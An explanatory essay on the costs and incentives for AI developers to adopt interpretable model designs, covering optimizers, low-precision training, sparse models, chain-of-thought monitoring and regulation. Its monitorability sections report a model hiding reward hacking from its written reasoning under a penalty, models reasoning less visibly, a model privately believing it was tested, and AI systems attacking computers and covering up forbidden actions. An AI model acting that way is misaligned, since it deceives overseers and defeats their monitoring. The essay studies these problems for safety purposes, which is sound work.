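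Researchers still disagree about why Muon works so well. Huang lists several explanations, including ones based on matrix norms, curvature and rare patterns in the data, and proposes another, that Muon's updates keep a layer's output in a form that helps later layers learn faster. In a two-layer linear network, using Muon instead of SGD for the first layer cut the number of training steps from 13,054 to 11,535. Helping the next layer learn faster doesn't make the first layer any easier for a person to read.

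Developers may not stay with Muon either. Su models the best single update *Q* for a weight matrix with gradient *G* as the solution to

$$\min_Q\; -\mathrm{Tr}(QG^{\top})+\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}\,H(\lVert Q\zeta\rVert)$$

The first term rewards following the gradient. The second penalises changes to the layer's output, averaged over random inputs $\zeta$. If the penalty *H* grows as the square of the change, the best update is proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent. If *H* suddenly becomes steep beyond some threshold, the best update approaches Muon's, with equal singular values. On GPT-2, Su found that *H* grew slightly faster than the square for larger changes. The best update would then have singular values closer together than the gradient's but not equal.

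This analysis assumes that curvature is the same in every direction, so it is only a rough guide. But if someone used it to build a faster optimizer, developers would have the same reason to switch as they had with Muon, regardless of how the new optimizer affected the model's features.

### Geometry that saves money

Low-precision arithmetic gives developers a financial reason to remove outliers. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Storing them on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory takes 25 chips at 16 bits and seven at 4 bits, not counting the memory for activations. Many chips also multiply faster in low precision, but this requires rounding the activations too, and outlier channels make that rounding less accurate.

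Developers could therefore adopt an outlier-free design without any interest in interpretability, but the flatter residual stream they would get may be no easier to interpret. They could also leave training unchanged and use other methods, such as rotating a finished model's activations before rounding them. So even the financial case for changing the optimizer depends on how well these methods work.

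Mixture-of-experts layers are a more promising example of a design that saves money and may also make models easier to interpret. If Herbst and colleagues are right about the neurons inside the experts, developers have already made some neurons easier to interpret at no extra cost.

### The price on a $500 million run

Suppose a developer plans to spend $500 million training a model. The table shows what it would cost to reach the same loss with other designs. The last column converts the extra compute into time, assuming the developer's training compute grows fourfold each year.

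| Design | Compute at equal loss | Cost of the run | Equivalent change in schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon instead of AdamW | 0.52 times | $260 million | about 6 months ahead |
| Outlier-Safe Pre-Training | 1.02 times | $510 million | 5 days behind |
| Any design with 1% higher loss | 1.22 times | $610 million | 7 weeks behind |
| Wide experts instead of a standard MoE | 5.5 times | $2.75 billion | 15 months behind |
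| Sparse weights, lower estimate | 100 times | $50 billion | 3.3 years behind |

These multipliers come from much smaller models, so they are only rough estimates. Muon would save about $65 million instead of $240 million if it matched the result that Frans and colleagues got with a 162-million-parameter model. The 2% overhead of Outlier-Safe Pre-Training adds $10 million, though its trillion-token model was also slightly weaker than the Adam one. TopK models aren't in the table because they mainly need wider layers, with eight times as many neurons per layer in the children's-story experiment.

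For a design with a small overhead, the indirect costs could easily exceed the direct ones. A new design needs new learning rates and other settings. If the developer tries 20 combinations on test models that each cost 1% as much as the final run, it spends $100 million, or ten times the 2% overhead. Engineers may also have to write new kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each operation on a chip. If the finished model would earn $100 million a week, launching it four weeks late would lose the developer $400 million.

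Muon's spread shows that developers will make the effort to switch optimizers when they expect to save a lot of compute. A design that improves only interpretability offers no such saving to offset that effort. If it also makes the finished model slower, the developer spends more each time someone uses it.

### Small models for reference

Gao and colleagues call their weight-sparse models "extremely expensive to train and deploy", and they don't propose using a hundred times as much compute to build frontier models this way. They mainly want to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They think that understanding such a model completely would help researchers develop a general theory of how these systems think.

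A frontier developer could probably afford to train a sparse equivalent of GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and a sparse equivalent might take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations per second, training would cost roughly $40 million to $400 million. Keeping such a model interpretable would be harder, since GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and this is already difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

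A reference model would help researchers understand frontier models only if the two work in similar ways. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes cataloguing patterns that recur in sparse models' circuits, then using them to decide what to look for in larger models. Bridges between sparse and dense models connect them more directly, but researchers have tried them only on a small scale.

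In the same post, OpenAI suggests two ways around the inefficiency of sparse training. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, which would remain cheaper to run. The other is to find more efficient ways to train interpretable models, which OpenAI thinks might be easier to put into production. Neither would require a developer to sell a model that performs worse than its competitors'.

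### What developers have given up so far

The best evidence of what developers will sacrifice for legibility concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to do this may be fragile, and asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Readable reasoning and readable neurons are different, but protecting either can conflict with making a model more capable.

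Google doesn't penalise what its Gemini models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) supported this policy with the example of a training run that had accidentally applied such a penalty. The run penalised reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training with a penalty on the model's reasoning, signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty taught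 it not to mention them.

Google's policy is sensible, but the company probably gives up very little by following it. The policy requires no extra compute, and a penalty that hides hacking without preventing it has little value. The policy also doesn't change the architecture. It is therefore not evidence that Google would accept a weaker model in exchange for more interpretable internals.

Other evidence suggests that developers are putting capability ahead of interpretability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes and better next-token prediction improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can make models better at controlling what they write. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their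 written reasoning as they scale.

Developers may already be releasing models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted a less legible model, but it released Astra anyway, even though its chief scientist had co-authored the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

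Anthropic has made a more visible sacrifice. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

If compute grows fourfold each year, six weeks of growth is worth about 17% more compute. That is close to the extra compute a design with 1% higher loss would need to make up the difference. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, so it probably loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by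 a median of two to three days. At the same growth rate, that is worth only about 1% more compute.

A delay also leaves the company free to train the model it had planned, whereas a less capable architecture would make that model and every later model that used it worse. Anthropic's decision is evidence that a leading developer will give up some time for safety, but it is little evidence of whether the company would sell a model that it knew was less capable than it could have been.

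### Better tools for ordinary models

Anthropic's interpretability team may have less use for readable designs than it once did. For years its main aim was to break models into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. In the update of December 3, 2026, Lindsey explains that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for production monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

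*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating activations into text. It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a residual-stream activation into a written description, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

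This method doesn't need features to line up with coordinates or neurons, since the first model learns to read whatever directions the activations use. Developers therefore have less reason to adopt designs that only rearrange features. They can also apply the method to a finished model and spend compute only on the activations they want to inspect. But writing a 100-token description takes about as much compute as generating 100 tokens with the original model, so describing one activation for every 100 tokens of output would roughly double the compute needed to generate text.

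The descriptions may also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret, although the descriptions become more informative as training goes on. Small readable models could help, because researchers could check a translator's descriptions against circuits they already understand. Korznikov and colleagues used their Sparse Transformer similarly, to test an SAE against known neurons. A developer might want a few such models for testing its tools, even if it never sold one.

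Ordinary neurons are also proving useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open-weight models based on what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

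These results make interpretable designs less urgent but give them a clearer purpose. If auditors work with neurons directly, an optimizer or activation function that made more neurons monosemantic would improve a method they already use. The developer could test whether the change helped auditors find more hidden behaviours, and evidence that it did would be more persuasive than a higher AutoInterp score.

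### The arguments for and against paying more

Assurance is the most important argument for adoption. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". OpenAI's sparse-circuits team hopes readable models will support better oversight and give early warning of dangerous behaviour, and it wants future systems to be easier to debug. Debugging has become more pressing since AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey explains that investigating such incidents often means working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

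But Amodei and Lindsey want models with readable internals, whatever method produces them, and neither argues for a special architecture. Groups that build readable models, such as the company Guide Labs and Gao's team at OpenAI, do argue for one. Their case would be much stronger if they could show an investigation that succeeded on a readable model but failed on an equally capable ordinary model, even with the best available tools.

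Competition is the main argument against expecting developers to adopt interpretable designs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom on safety. A developer that accepted a 22% compute penalty on its own would fall behind rivals that didn't. The penalty would matter less if all developers slowed down together, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development. But developers could slow down together without agreeing to use the same architecture, and each could still use its limited compute on the most capable design.

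Amodei also describes a race to the top, in which job candidates and customers favour companies with responsible practices, pushing other companies to copy them. Readable designs could spread this way if one leading company adopted them first. Outsiders would also need to be able to tell that a model was more readable, which is difficult while the usual measures of legibility are unreliable.

The benefit is also uncertain. OpenAI says there is no guarantee that its approach will work for more capable systems. A developer would have to pay for a large training run to find out.

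### Whether the law rewards readable models

The two main laws already in force for frontier developers, one in California and one in the European Union, don't seem to reward interpretable designs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and they can do both with an ordinary dense model.

The EU's AI Act comes slightly closer to requiring interpretable designs. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and the reasons for their main design choices, and developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. But a developer can document an architecture fully without being able to explain what its neurons do. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which apply later, require systems to be transparent enough for the organisations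 using them to interpret and use the output. They don't require the network itself to have interpretable parts.

Future laws could increase demand for interpretable models. Amodei proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. Auditors and embedded evaluators might find readable models easier to examine. But a law would favour readable models over ordinary ones with good tools only if it required a level of evidence that only readable models could provide, and nobody has yet shown that such a level exists.
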